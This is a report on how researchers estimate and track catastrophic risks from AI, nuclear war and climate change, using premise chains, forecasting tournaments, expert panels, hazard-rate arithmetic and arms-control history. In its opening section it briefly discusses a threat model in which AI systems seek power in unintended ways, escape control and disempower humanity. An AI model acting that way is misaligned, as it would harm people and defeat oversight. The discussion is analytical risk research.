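| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems seek power in ways that do over a trillion dollars of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
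| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10%.

Small changes in the probabilities of the premises can change the result a lot. Raising each of the first five by ten percentage points would bring the total to 12%, and lowering each by ten points would bring it to 1.8%. Two people could therefore disagree only mildly about every premise and still reach answers that differ by a factor of almost seven. The reviewers who gave their own estimates disagreed much more than that, with answers ranging from below one in a million to above three in four.

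Some critics think a chain like this gives too low a probability. People are reluctant to give any premise a probability near 100%, so adding premises tends to shrink the product. People also find it hard to judge a later premise as if all the earlier ones were already true. For example, if AI systems had done a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power, the methods for controlling them would already have failed, which should raise the chance of further failures. A chain also describes only one route to disaster. Carlsmith's leaves out catastrophes caused by people who deliberately misuse AI, which a fault tree would add through an OR gate.

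However, the chain of premises may leave out ways to avoid catastrophe. People could notice smaller failures and stop using the systems responsible, and anyone who overlooks this will assign too high a probability to the later premises. Carlsmith's model helps locate such disagreements but provides no data to settle them.

The chain is still useful for working out how much the rapid growth of AI capability should change an estimate. That growth is most directly relevant to the first premise. If we became certain of that premise, the total would rise only from 5% to 8%, and if we became certain of the second too, it would reach 10%. A much higher estimate would also require believing that AI is harder to control than Carlsmith thought, or that people would be worse at containing a failure.

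However, capability could affect those later premises indirectly. If powerful systems arrive in 2030 instead of 2060, researchers have less time to learn how to control them, and something has more years to go wrong before 2070. Faster progress could therefore increase the risk by more than its effect on the first two premises alone, but how much more is a matter of judgement.

Newer work describes the steps in more detail. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, mapped routes from AI systems to harm for six risks, including cyber attacks and both sudden and gradual loss of control. In the route for biological weapons, a model with dangerous knowledge leads to the release of a biological agent, which causes mass injury and death. The maps are meant to show where someone could intervene, and they do not attach probabilities to the steps.

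Chin also separates linear pathways, such as the one for weapons, from non-linear ones, where feedback loops and small failures in closely connected systems combine in unexpected ways. Multiplying the probabilities of successive steps works much better for linear pathways. For example, AI companies might take more risks because their rivals do, which would give the rivals a reason to take still more, and a model with a fixed probability for each step would leave out this feedback.

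A few researchers have begun to connect test results to probabilities of harm. In a 2025 pilot study, Malcolm Murray and colleagues gave experts information about Cybench, an AI benchmark for cyber security, and asked them to estimate probabilities in a misuse scenario. This method could eventually show how the estimated risk changes as models improve. However, the link from test results to actual harm is still the experts' opinion, so a precisely measured score does not produce an equally precise estimate of risk.

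### Which inputs are measured and which are judged

| | Mostly measured | Mostly calculated from scientific models | Mostly judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme warming | Emissions, greenhouse gases, temperature | Climate sensitivity, changes in weather and harvests | Future policy, social breakdown |
| Nuclear war | Warheads, past false alarms | Cooling from soot at a given height, harvests | Crises, launch decisions, targets, responses to famine |
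| AI catastrophe | Performance in tests, some incidents | Very little | Misuse, unwanted goals, loss of control, human responses |

For all three risks, the steps that involve human decisions are the hardest to estimate. These steps matter least for near-term climate change, because scientists can predict much of the warming without knowing how societies will react to it. For nuclear war, human decisions determine whether a war starts and how many people starve after it. For AI, they affect almost every step, and the behaviour of future AI systems is another unknown.

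The models differ in which trends they can detect. Climate models can take in new measurements every year, so a change in emissions soon changes the projected warming. The published estimates of accidental nuclear war still depend on false alarms from more than forty years ago. For AI, the measurements change within months, but they mostly cover what systems can do, which is only the first of the steps leading to a catastrophe. A new estimate of AI risk may therefore rise because capability has visibly increased, while the estimates for the later steps stay the same for lack of evidence.

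## Forecasting tournaments and expert surveys

When researchers can neither measure nor simulate part of a risk, they ask people to estimate probabilities. Since 2022 they have put carefully defined questions to large groups of experts and forecasters and compared the answers. A single answer about 2100 shows only how large someone believes a risk is. To learn about a trend, researchers have to compare answers about different dates or answers given at different times.

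### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The largest exercise of this kind was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The institute recruited 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, who are generalists with a measured record of accuracy on short-term questions.

The participants made forecasts, discussed them in teams, wrote down their reasons and revised their numbers over four stages. Karger said in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), that the organisers spent about six months on definitions. The organisers defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years.

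Tournaments normally reward accuracy, but a forecast made in 2022 about 2100 cannot be checked in time to award a prize. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock had already warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that ordinary tournaments suit this subject badly because feedback comes so slowly. The organisers therefore used reciprocal scoring for dates after 2030. Each participant also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and the best predictions scored highest. The hope is that people who expect others to look for the truth will look for it too. Participants could also win prizes for well-argued reasons.

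Reciprocal scoring can reward knowing one's colleagues as well as knowing the subject. According to Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, superforecasters scored higher than experts because they better predicted the forecasts of other superforecasters. The two groups predicted experts' forecasts about equally well. Superforecasters are a small community whose members have often discussed forecasts with one another.

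The median forecasts at the end of the tournament were:

| Cause of the catastrophe, and who forecast it | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, superforecasters | 0.5% | 1.83% | 4% |
| Nuclear weapons, 13 nuclear experts | 1% | 3.4% | 8% |
| AI, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI, 30 AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Natural hazards such as asteroids, superforecasters | 0.0026% | 0.015% | 0.05% |
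| Any cause, superforecasters | 0.85% | 3.85% | 9.05% |

Superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 was about twice as likely as an AI catastrophe. But AI specialists gave an AI catastrophe a higher probability than nuclear specialists gave a nuclear one.

Hadshar's table of forecasts by cause has no row for climate change, though the tournament did ask about measurable quantities related to climate, such as global temperature and the cost of clean hydrogen. The superforecasters' figures for nuclear weapons, AI, disease and natural hazards add up to about 8% by 2100, one percentage point less than their figure for all causes combined. That difference shouldn't be treated as their forecast for climate change, because medians for separate causes don't have to add up to the median for the total, and the disease figures come from a follow-up survey.

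The definition also suits sudden disasters better than slow ones. If warming killed 800 million people evenly over fifty years, about 80 million, or about 1% of humanity, would die in any five-year period, so the warming would never count as a catastrophe.

### What the forecasts imply for each year

To compare forecasts that cover different numbers of years, one can turn the formula for cumulative probability round, so that it gives the average hazard rate between two dates. If P₁ is the probability by the year T₁, and P₂ the probability by T₂, the rate is

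h = (ln(1 − P₁) − ln(1 − P₂)) / (T₂ − T₁)

For nuclear weapons between 2030 and 2050, the superforecasters' medians give (ln 0.995 − ln 0.9817)/20, or about 0.067% a year. The same calculation for the other medians gives:

| Average yearly chance of a catastrophe | November 2022–2030 | 2031–2050 | 2051–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, superforecasters | 0.061% | 0.067% | 0.045% |
| Nuclear weapons, nuclear experts | 0.12% | 0.12% | 0.10% |
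| AI, superforecasters | 0.0012% | 0.036% | 0.028% |
| AI, AI experts | 0.043% | 0.24% | 0.15% |
| Natural hazards, superforecasters | 0.0003% | 0.0006% | 0.0007% |

The natural hazards are a check on the method because the yearly chance of an asteroid strike or a huge eruption is practically constant. Their implied rate still doubles, so changes of a factor of two could come from the difficulty of choosing between very small numbers. By that standard, the nuclear rates are flat for both groups.

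The implied AI risk rises far more than that, about thirtyfold for the superforecasters and almost sixfold for the experts. It then falls slightly, but by less than a factor of two, so it is safer to say that the rate levels off. If the superforecasters' hazard rate had instead kept growing exponentially at the pace implied by their first two medians, it would have doubled every 3.4 years. An AI catastrophe would then have become more likely than not by about 2073 and almost certain well before 2100, but they put the probability by 2100 at 2.13%. The experts' first two medians imply a slower doubling, every 6.3 years, but from a higher start, so exponential growth would also have made a catastrophe almost certain by 2100, compared with the 12% they forecast.

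The rate may level off because the forecasters expect better safeguards, or because they expect the most dangerous period to be when people first build very capable AI. It can also level off without any change in the danger. For example, a forecaster might think there is a 10% chance that AI brings a catastrophe risk of 2% a year from 2031 onwards, and a 90% chance that it brings none. The implied rate is then about 0.17% a year up to 2050 and 0.09% after that. It falls because surviving until 2050 would be evidence that AI is harmless.

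#### One person's curve and the group's

The medians for different dates may come from different people, so the trend they suggest may not match any one forecaster's view. For example, three forecasters might give 1%, 2% and 5% for 2050 and, in the same order, 10%, 3% and 6% for 2100. The median rises by four percentage points, from 2% to 6%, but the individual forecasts rise by nine, one and one. To find out how forecasters expect the risk to change over time, one would have to calculate each person's rates before summarising them.

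The institute also surveyed 478 members of the public, who gave a median 1% chance that nuclear weapons would cause human extinction (defined as fewer than 5,000 survivors) by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. Taken literally, the first two figures imply no danger between 2030 and 2050. More likely, people had a general sense that the chance was low and hardly adjusted it for the number of years. Experts may do the same to a lesser degree, which would make a constant danger look like a falling one. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that researchers do not know how best to obtain forecasts of very unlikely events.

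#### Is the present unusually dangerous?

The nuclear forecasters argued directly about the trend. One team described two camps. The first spread the probability evenly over time, while the second thought the period up to the end of 2024 was unusually risky because of the war in Ukraine. People in the first camp accused the second of giving too much weight to recent news.

This dispute hardly affects the long-range medians, because a two-year crisis can't change a fifty-year average very much. It does affect forecasts of a smaller event, the use of a nuclear weapon that kills more than 1,000 people. Superforecasters gave this a 1.5% chance by the end of 2024 and 4% by the end of 2030, which implies about 0.7% a year at first and 0.4% a year afterwards. So they seem to have expected a temporary rise in danger, although again by less than a factor of two.

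Superforecasters expected more warheads and more nuclear-armed states than experts did, but gave lower probabilities of nuclear war, so they didn't treat the number of weapons as a guide to the chance of war. Very few experts answered those questions, and only one nuclear expert forecast the warhead count.

#### Why discussion did not settle it

Experts and superforecasters did not change each other's minds much in four months, although the organisers had hoped they would, according to *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). The people most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried others were. Karger and colleagues think participants may have looked for evidence that confirmed their views because a wrong long-range forecast would not embarrass them soon.

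Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* (2023) quotes a complaint from Peter McCluskey, a participating superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most. He noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning among the people he dealt with, though he met only a small fraction of the 169 participants. The organisers had also spread the discussion over 59 questions, which left little time for the main disagreements.

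The institute later brought together 22 people with more extreme views. The concerned group put the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 25%, and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. The participants spent 50 to 100 hours on the subject and, in Karger's judgement, understood each other's arguments, but they hardly converged.

They agreed much more about the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30% chance of extinction or another very bad outcome from AI, and the concerned group gave 40%. These answers imply that the average annual risk falls after 2100 for the concerned group, from about 0.37% to roughly 0.02%, and rises for the sceptics, from about 0.001% to roughly 0.04%. Part of the sceptics' rise may be due to the thousand-year question covering other disasters besides extinction, including the death of half of humanity. This wider definition can't explain the concerned group's fall,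 because it would only have raised their later figure.

So two people's estimates of AI risk this century can differ by a factor of 250 mainly because they disagree about when the risk will arrive. A sceptic in this group might well accept that the risk is growing.

### How accurate were the forecasters?

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025) compared those answers with the forecasts.

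Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress. An AI system reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across this question and three about AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%. These errors are large and in the same direction, but they are not independent, because one burst of progress in language models explains most of them.

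The forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.6 million. Even 0.6 million tonnes would have been only about 0.001% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions, so the shortfall has made almost no difference to warming so far, but it is a reason to doubt plans that rely on such machines later.

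AI has advanced faster than the forecasters expected and clean technology more slowly, so the long-range estimates of the risks from AI and climate change should perhaps be higher. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters who had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225% put it at 1% if they assumed that AI able to replace human labour would exist by 2070. Their estimate could therefore more than quadruple if they became sure that such AI was coming, even if they thought it no more dangerous than before. The experts' estimate would triple, from 2% to 6%.

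The study found no basis for giving more weight to the long-range views of people who did best on the short-range questions. The correlations between accuracy on those 38 questions and beliefs about the risks by 2100 were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, although experts did better on AI.

This doesn't prove that accuracy is irrelevant to long-range judgement, because the 38 questions are a small sample and many concerned unlikely events that didn't happen. Nearly everyone scores well on such questions. When a rare disaster doesn't occur, a forecaster who gave it a 0.1% chance scores almost the same as one who gave it 2%.

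Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The group's median forecast was much more accurate than a typical member's. There was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule. For drivers such as temperature or benchmark scores, extending the past trend may therefore work as well as asking a panel over two or three years. This method can't be used for catastrophes, because there is no series of past catastrophes to extend.

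#### Forecasts from 1988 and 1997

A few forecasts are old enough to test over decades. In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock asked specialists and generalists about slow-changing features of world politics, and he and his colleagues assessed the answers in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2023). They chose these features to give the forecasters a fair chance, since things that seldom change are easier to predict far ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders.

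*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) lists a 1997 survey in which 11 nuclear experts put the chance that someone would use nuclear weapons in combat by 2047 at 29%, and 23 non-experts put it at 30%. Expertise helped with a driver of the risk, but the two groups' forecasts of the risk itself show no sign yet of a difference to test.

The forecast of 29% amounts to about 0.7% a year. If it was right, the chance of getting from 1997 to 2026 without a nuclear attack was 82%. If the true annual rate was a tenth as high, the chance was 98%. Almost three decades without an attack are therefore only weak evidence for the lower rate over the higher one.

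### Nuclear forecasts in 2024

Williams and colleagues ran the largest survey of nuclear experts so far. They asked 110 experts and 41 superforecasters how likely it was that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045, the centenary of Hiroshima. The median expert said 5% and the median superforecaster 1%. A sample of the US public said 10%. The typical expert or superforecaster spent nine hours on the surveys and wrote about 4,200 words explaining their answers.

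Compared with the 2022 tournament, these answers imply opposite trends. The experts' 5% is about 0.25% a year, twice the rate implied by the nuclear experts' answers in 2022. The superforecasters' 1% is about 0.05% a year, slightly less than in 2022. Both rates should have risen even if nobody had changed their mind, because the threshold fell from a tenth of humanity to 10 million deaths. The most likely explanation for the superforecasters' lower figure is that the two studies asked different people.

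Comparisons with older surveys are even more misleading. In 2005, the median estimate among 79 security experts was a 20% chance of any nuclear attack within ten years, or 2.2% a year. In 2022, the nuclear experts put the chance of nuclear weapons killing a tenth of humanity at about 0.1% a year. Because these estimates are for different events, charting them together would wrongly suggest that the danger had fallen to a twentieth of its earlier level.

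The 2024 study is more useful for showing which events would change the experts' estimates of risk. They put the chance of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan by 2030 at 25% and said an invasion would roughly double the risk of a nuclear catastrophe. They gave the same chance to Iran acquiring nuclear weapons by 2030, which they said would raise the risk by half. They gave violent conflict between Russia and NATO only a 5% chance but said it would triple the risk. Several events that make headlines, including a North Korean nuclear test and summits between rivals, made no difference to the typical answer.

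Such conditional forecasts also show how much an estimate should fall when a feared event doesn't happen. If the overall risk is 5%, and an invasion of Taiwan with a 25% chance would raise it to 10%, then the risk without an invasion must be about 3.3%, because a quarter of 10% plus three-quarters of 3.3% is 5%. Someone who holds these views should lower their estimate by a third once they learn that there will be no invasion by 2030. If the experts' median had not fallen by then, something else must have made them more worried.

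Gaps in the sample may have raised or lowered these estimates. About as many experts came from South Asia as from the United States, but very few came from East Asia, Eastern Europe or the Middle East, where several of the rivalries in question lie.

### AI, climate and war on one scale

Few surveys ask the same people about AI, climate change and war. A small exception is from October 2024, when seven members of the forecasting group Samotsvety estimated the chance that various causes would directly kill more than a million people in any single year of the next ten.

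| Cause | Combined estimate | Range of individual answers |
|---|---|---|
| War of any kind | 23% | 18–40% |
| A third world war | 12% | 5–40% |
| AI | 10% | 1–40% |
| Climate change | 2.5% | 1–5% |

(The figures come from the group's summary. Its more detailed notes give 25% for war and 15% for a world war.)

The causes overlap, so the rows cannot be added together. If an army used a biological weapon designed by AI in a world war, the deaths would count under war, world war, AI and biological weapons. One forecaster thought war was fairly likely, largely because of very capable AI. A rise in expected AI capability would therefore raise the estimates in several rows at once.

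The threshold matters most for climate. One forecaster cited a World Health Organization projection of 250,000 extra deaths a year from climate change by 2050. At that rate, climate change would kill 10 million people in forty years without coming near a million in any one year. The low figure for climate means these forecasters did not expect a sudden climate disaster soon, but it is weak evidence about the total harm from climate change. Only three of the seven forecasters answered the climate question.

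The combined estimate for AI also depends on the method used to combine the answers. Six people gave 1%, 2%, 10%, 16%, 35% and 40%. Samotsvety took the geometric mean of the odds, which gives about 10%. The median is 13%, and the ordinary average is 17%. If one survey reported the geometric mean and a later survey reported the ordinary average, the risk would seem to have risen by almost three-quarters even though nobody had changed their answer.

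#### AI and epidemics

In July 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute published a study of how much AI might raise the risk of epidemics. Biology and biosecurity experts put the chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3% a year. They said it would rise to 1.5% if AI matched a leading team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems. Most did not expect AI to do so until after 2030, but the study's tests suggested that one model already had.

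By the experts' own reasoning, the yearly risk was therefore already five times what they had thought. A jump in their estimate would have been evidential, because only their knowledge of the AI had changed, not the AI itself or their view of how capability leads to danger. The underlying danger might still have grown while the models were improving.

The fivefold rise is still the experts' judgement. In a trial that same summer, Active Site gave novices AI models to use in a real laboratory, and their success rate did not detectably improve. The experts may have been thinking of more skilled people, whom the trial did not test.

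### Asking the same people again

A survey can show a trend only if it repeats the same question, preferably to the same people. Otherwise a change in the result may come from new wording or new participants. In the 2022 tournament, AI experts put AI risk by 2100 at 12% and superforecasters put it at about 2%. A panel with equal numbers of each would average about 7%. If the next panel had three experts for every superforecaster, the average would be 9.5%, and the risk would seem to have grown by about a third even though neither group had changed its forecast.

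The question should also cover a period of constant length, such as the next ten years, since a fixed deadline of 2100 leaves a shorter period with each survey. A panel could also revise its estimate of past risk. Suppose it put the annual risk at 0.1% in 2022 and 0.2% in 2026. If it now thinks the 2022 risk was also 0.2%, its higher estimate reflects what it has learned rather than an increase in the risk.

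Karger compared risk forecasts with the Survey of Professional Forecasters, in which American forecasters have made predictions about the economy since the 1960s. No equally long series of forecasts exists for AI, climate or nuclear catastrophe. The existing series are short, or their participants change.

#### Repeated questions about AI and nuclear war

The tournament's organisers asked a few of its forecasters again in May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Astral Codex Ten reports that most did not change their forecasts. Over roughly the same period, the estimated chance of an AI catastrophe on Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts, rose from 6% to 15%. The estimate there for a catastrophe from any cause rose proportionally much less, from 30% to 38%.

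The Metaculus users may have reacted to the new models, or new users may have arrived because of them. In October 2024 a Samotsvety forecaster quoted a Metaculus figure of only 5% for AI killing a tenth of humanity by 2100. Either the users had changed their minds again or the figures came from differently worded questions.

The research group AI Impacts surveyed researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences in 2016, 2022 and 2023. In the 2022 survey, they saw an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2060. In the 2023 survey, that date was 2047. But their median probability that such AI would lead to an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction, was 5% in all three surveys.

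That 5% can remain stable while the risk by any fixed date grows, because the question about outcomes has no deadline. The answer need not change if the same danger arrives thirteen years sooner. The stable figure does suggest that these researchers didn't expect earlier arrival to make the outcome much worse. But the respondents differed from one survey to the next, and so many people entered the field between 2016 and 2023 that the median might have stayed the same even if some researchers changed their minds.

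For nuclear war, the clearest repeated measure is of American public opinion. In polls cited by Williams and colleagues, the share of US adults who thought a nuclear war within ten years was very or fairly likely rose from 34% in February 2022 to 67% in February 2024. The first poll took place four days after Russia invaded Ukraine, so the invasion alone does not explain the increase. The increase also does not show that the danger doubled. Respondents did not give probabilities, and a person who moved from "not very likely" to "fairly likely" may have changed their estimate only slightly.

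#### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel is the best prospect for a true time series. The Forecasting Research Institute started it in June 2025 and plans to continue it until 2028. The panel regularly surveys more than 300 experts, including computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry and policy specialists, as well as 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.

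The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the results of the ninth survey, from May and June 2026. The survey used the tournament's threshold for a catastrophe, the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, but respondents estimated the risk from AI under two scenarios for 2030. AI is just a capable assistant in the slow scenario, and matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks in the rapid one.

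| Median expert's chance of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

With slow progress, the implied rate rises from about 0.02% a year before 2031 to 0.05% in the following two decades, then returns to about 0.02%. With rapid progress, it is about 0.2% a year from now until 2050 and half that afterwards. Again, the experts' medians don't imply exponential growth over the century.

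Whether the experts see AI risk as rising therefore depends a good deal on which scenario they expect. Someone who accepts the medians and gives the rapid scenario a 25% chance, with slow progress otherwise, should put the risk by 2100 at 4%. If news about AI raises that 25% to 50%, the risk becomes 6%. The estimate rises by half although the person's view of each scenario is the same. (This ignores everything between the two scenarios.)

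Any average of the two scenarios gives less than 10% by 2100, while the AI experts in the 2022 tournament gave 12%. The gap probably reflects a difference in participants rather than a fall in concern despite rapid progress. The tournament's organizers chose its AI experts for their work on catastrophic risk, while the panel includes many economists and others who may never have studied it.

The experts also put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15% if AI progress is rapid, and the typical expert attributed about two-thirds of that risk to AI. In the slow scenario, AI's share was about 30%. A shift from the slow to the rapid scenario would therefore reduce the share from other risks, such as nuclear war and climate change, without making them any less dangerous.

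Asking the same people again doesn't help if they understand the question differently from the researchers. In an early survey, the panel predicted what share of its members would say in 2030 that the world most resembled a rapid scenario. The average expert's answer was 23%, which the institute first described as a 23% chance of rapid progress. It corrected the wording after readers objected. Someone who is almost sure that 23% of the panel will choose the rapid scenario might still think rapid progress is very unlikely.

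The ninth survey also covered a much smaller disaster, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. Experts gave this a 62% chance by 2050, superforecasters 70% and the public 35%. Both experts and superforecasters thought that if it happens, there is an even chance it will happen by 2035. Multiplying the experts' two figures gives about a 31% chance by 2035. Forecasts of this kind could be tested within a decade, especially if the panel also forecast the number of such events, but this would test only the forecasts of smaller disasters. The forecasters disagreed about whether a warning event would lead governments to act before AI could kill a tenth of humanity.

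## Policy responses and whether they hold risk down

Long-range forecasts depend heavily on whether people will act on a warning. Growth can stop because it reaches a physical limit, such as a finite stock of coal, because chips, electricity or plutonium run short, or because people see where a trend is heading and change it. Physical limits are the best understood, but for AI, climate change and nuclear weapons they are too distant to offer much reassurance. Shortages are harder to predict, since high prices encourage people to find substitutes. People's response is the least certain limit, because they may act too late and can later reverse what they did.

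### Sleepwalk bias and its opposite

Forecasters often underestimate how hard people will work to avoid a disaster. Schubert (2016), in *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk*, calls this "sleepwalk bias". His examples include Marx's expectation that the ruling classes would fail to avert a revolution, and the Y2K bug, a computer date-storage fault that programmers repaired before 2000.

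Schubert suggests two causes. One is that extending a trend is easier than working out how people will react to it. The other is that forecasters confuse predictions, meaning what they would bet on, with warnings about what will happen unless someone acts.

An alarming prediction can prompt action that makes it false. Suppose the chance of a disaster is 30% if nobody worries about it, and each percentage point in a published forecast prompts enough action to lower that chance by half a point. A forecast of 30% then lowers the true chance to 15%, while a forecast of 5% lowers it only to 27.5%. Only a forecast of 20% is accurate. If governments act only on forecasts of 10% or more, and their action cuts the chance from 15% to 2%, no published number can be accurate. *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* recommends conditional predictions for such cases, which in this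 example would be a 15% chance without action and a 2% chance with it.

The opposite error is to assume that somebody will act. Commenters on Schubert's post pointed out that diplomats had more than a month to prevent the First World War but failed. They also mentioned the 2008 financial crisis, where confidence in a response made the danger worse because traders who believed the authorities had tamed recessions could take reckless risks.

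Ord had expected a clear and present danger to unite humanity, but he found that Covid did so for only a few months before people split along existing political lines. Spending on defences against future pandemics was also disappointing.

These examples don't show which error is more common. Finding out would take a representative sample of past warnings, as one commenter noted. It is also hard to know whether a disaster that people claim to have averted would otherwise have happened.

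Schubert thinks people are more likely to sleepwalk into a disaster if it comes too fast, is hard to see coming or seems less urgent than voters' other concerns. Conflict, the temptation to leave the work to others and unexpected technical difficulty also make this more likely. A nuclear crisis can move very fast and takes place between enemies. Climate change is slow, but each country gains by leaving emissions cuts to others. AI could involve almost all of these problems, since companies and states are competing and nobody knows how hard it will be to control much more capable systems.

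### What cut the nuclear arsenals

Three explanations for the fall in nuclear arsenals are treaties, the end of the Cold War and the retirement of obsolete weapons. The US government has declassified its yearly stockpile figures, so it is possible to compare the cuts with the dates of the treaties:

| Period | US stockpile, start and end | Average fall per year | Main events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1967–1989 | 31,255 to 22,217 | 411 | Retirement of old weapons, first limits on missiles |
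| 1989–1994 | 22,217 to 10,979 | 2,248 | End of the Cold War |
| 1994–2003 | 10,979 to 10,027 | 106 | START I treaty in force |
| 2003–2009 | 10,027 to 5,113 | 819 | Cuts ordered by President George W. Bush |
| 2009–2023 | 5,113 to 3,748 | 98 | New START in force from 2011 |

The US nuclear stockpile halved between 1989 and 1994, before START I took effect in December 1994. Many of the cuts followed President George H. W. Bush's announcement in September 1991 that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from service abroad and at sea. Soviet President Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later. The two leaders signed no treaty for these cuts and arranged no inspections.

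This comparison is somewhat unfair to the treaties. START I and New START limited deployed long-range weapons, not the whole stockpile, and START I cut those from over 10,000 on each side to 6,000 by its own counting rules. Bush and Gorbachev had signed START I two months before the speech, which probably made unilateral cuts seem safer. So the cuts were fast mostly because the Cold War ended, while the treaties helped make them predictable and harder to reverse. In *The Aftermath*, the Federation of American Scientists attributes the reductions of the past 15 years to treaty limits and the two countries' modernisation plans, which they made expecting the limits to stay.

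Much of the decline in American nuclear weapons before 1989 came from retiring large numbers of older weapons and replacing them with fewer, more accurate ones. This did not reduce the world total at first, because the Soviet Union was still building more. A country can replace every weapon it retires, so retirement lowers the count only if its leaders think they need fewer.

### After New START

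New START expired on 5 February 2026. It had limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. For the first time since 1972, no treaty limits their long-range nuclear weapons.

The New START limits largely held even after verification broke down. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023, which ended the exchange of data. The US State Department still found no large-scale Russian activity above the limits, though it said Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit in 2024. This suggests the two countries kept to the limits mostly because it suited them, and they may continue to for a time.

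The United States and Russia could expand their deployed arsenals quickly. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the United States could load hundreds of stored weapons onto bombers within days or weeks, and could realistically add 400 to 500 warheads to its submarines over many months. Reloading its 50 empty missile silos would probably take several years. Russia could add about 400 warheads to its land-based missiles, 200 to 300 to its submarines and hundreds more to its bombers. Both deployed arsenals could nearly double, although the Federation thinks a maximum increase is highly unlikely.

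None of this would show in the world's warhead total. SIPRI expects both countries' deployments to rise in the years ahead.

Diplomacy since New START expired has produced meetings but no new limits. Putin had offered to observe the treaty's limits for another year, but the United States let it lapse without replying, according to Liang's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (2026). The Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026) reports that Russia and the United States agreed to restore high-level military talks, suspended since 2021. In October, officials from the five nuclear states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty met in New York, but none of their governments has described the outcome, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026).

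On 19 November, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement set out no steps towards limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). In a small sign of movement, Xi did not repeat China's usual demand for deep American and Russian cuts before it would negotiate. But Trump told Reuters that a deal would be very hard to achieve, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says nuclear arms limits with China, Russia will be very hard to achieve*. The next day, Russian Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov said the conditions for official disarmament talks still did not exist, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti's *Рябков* (2026).

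Governments can reduce the yearly chance of war without cutting any weapons. The United States and Russia still run several Cold War arrangements for this purpose, including centres that exchange messages around the clock. On 11 September 2001, the centres helped assure Russian leaders that the American alert was not aimed at them. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* suggests China could set up a similar centre and join an agreement to announce missile launches in advance.

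Fewer people are now available to negotiate such agreements. Ord notes that the MacArthur Foundation stopped funding work on nuclear peace and arms reduction, after having provided about 45% of the money for it. The US government has also cut budgets at the State Department and other agencies that would work on a new treaty.

### Why emissions forecasts fell

For years, many climate studies treated the emissions scenario RCP 8.5 as what would happen without climate policy. In *Emissions – the 'business as usual' story is misleading* (2020), the climate researchers Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters objected that its designers had meant it as an unlikely, high-risk future. It was near the 90th percentile of the no-policy scenarios then available. By 2100, coal use would have grown about fivefold, requiring more coal than some estimates of the recoverable supply, and annual carbon dioxide emissions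 from fossil fuels would have reached about 105 billion tonnes, nearly three times the present level.

Christopher Schwalm, Spencer Glendon and Philip Duffy defended the scenario later that year in *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions*, showing that total emissions from 2005 to 2020 were within 1% of the scenario's total. Hausfather and Peters replied that the apparent match depended on emissions from land use, and that projections of fossil fuel emissions were already well below the scenario. The match is also weak evidence about 2100, because the standard pathways had barely separated by 2020.

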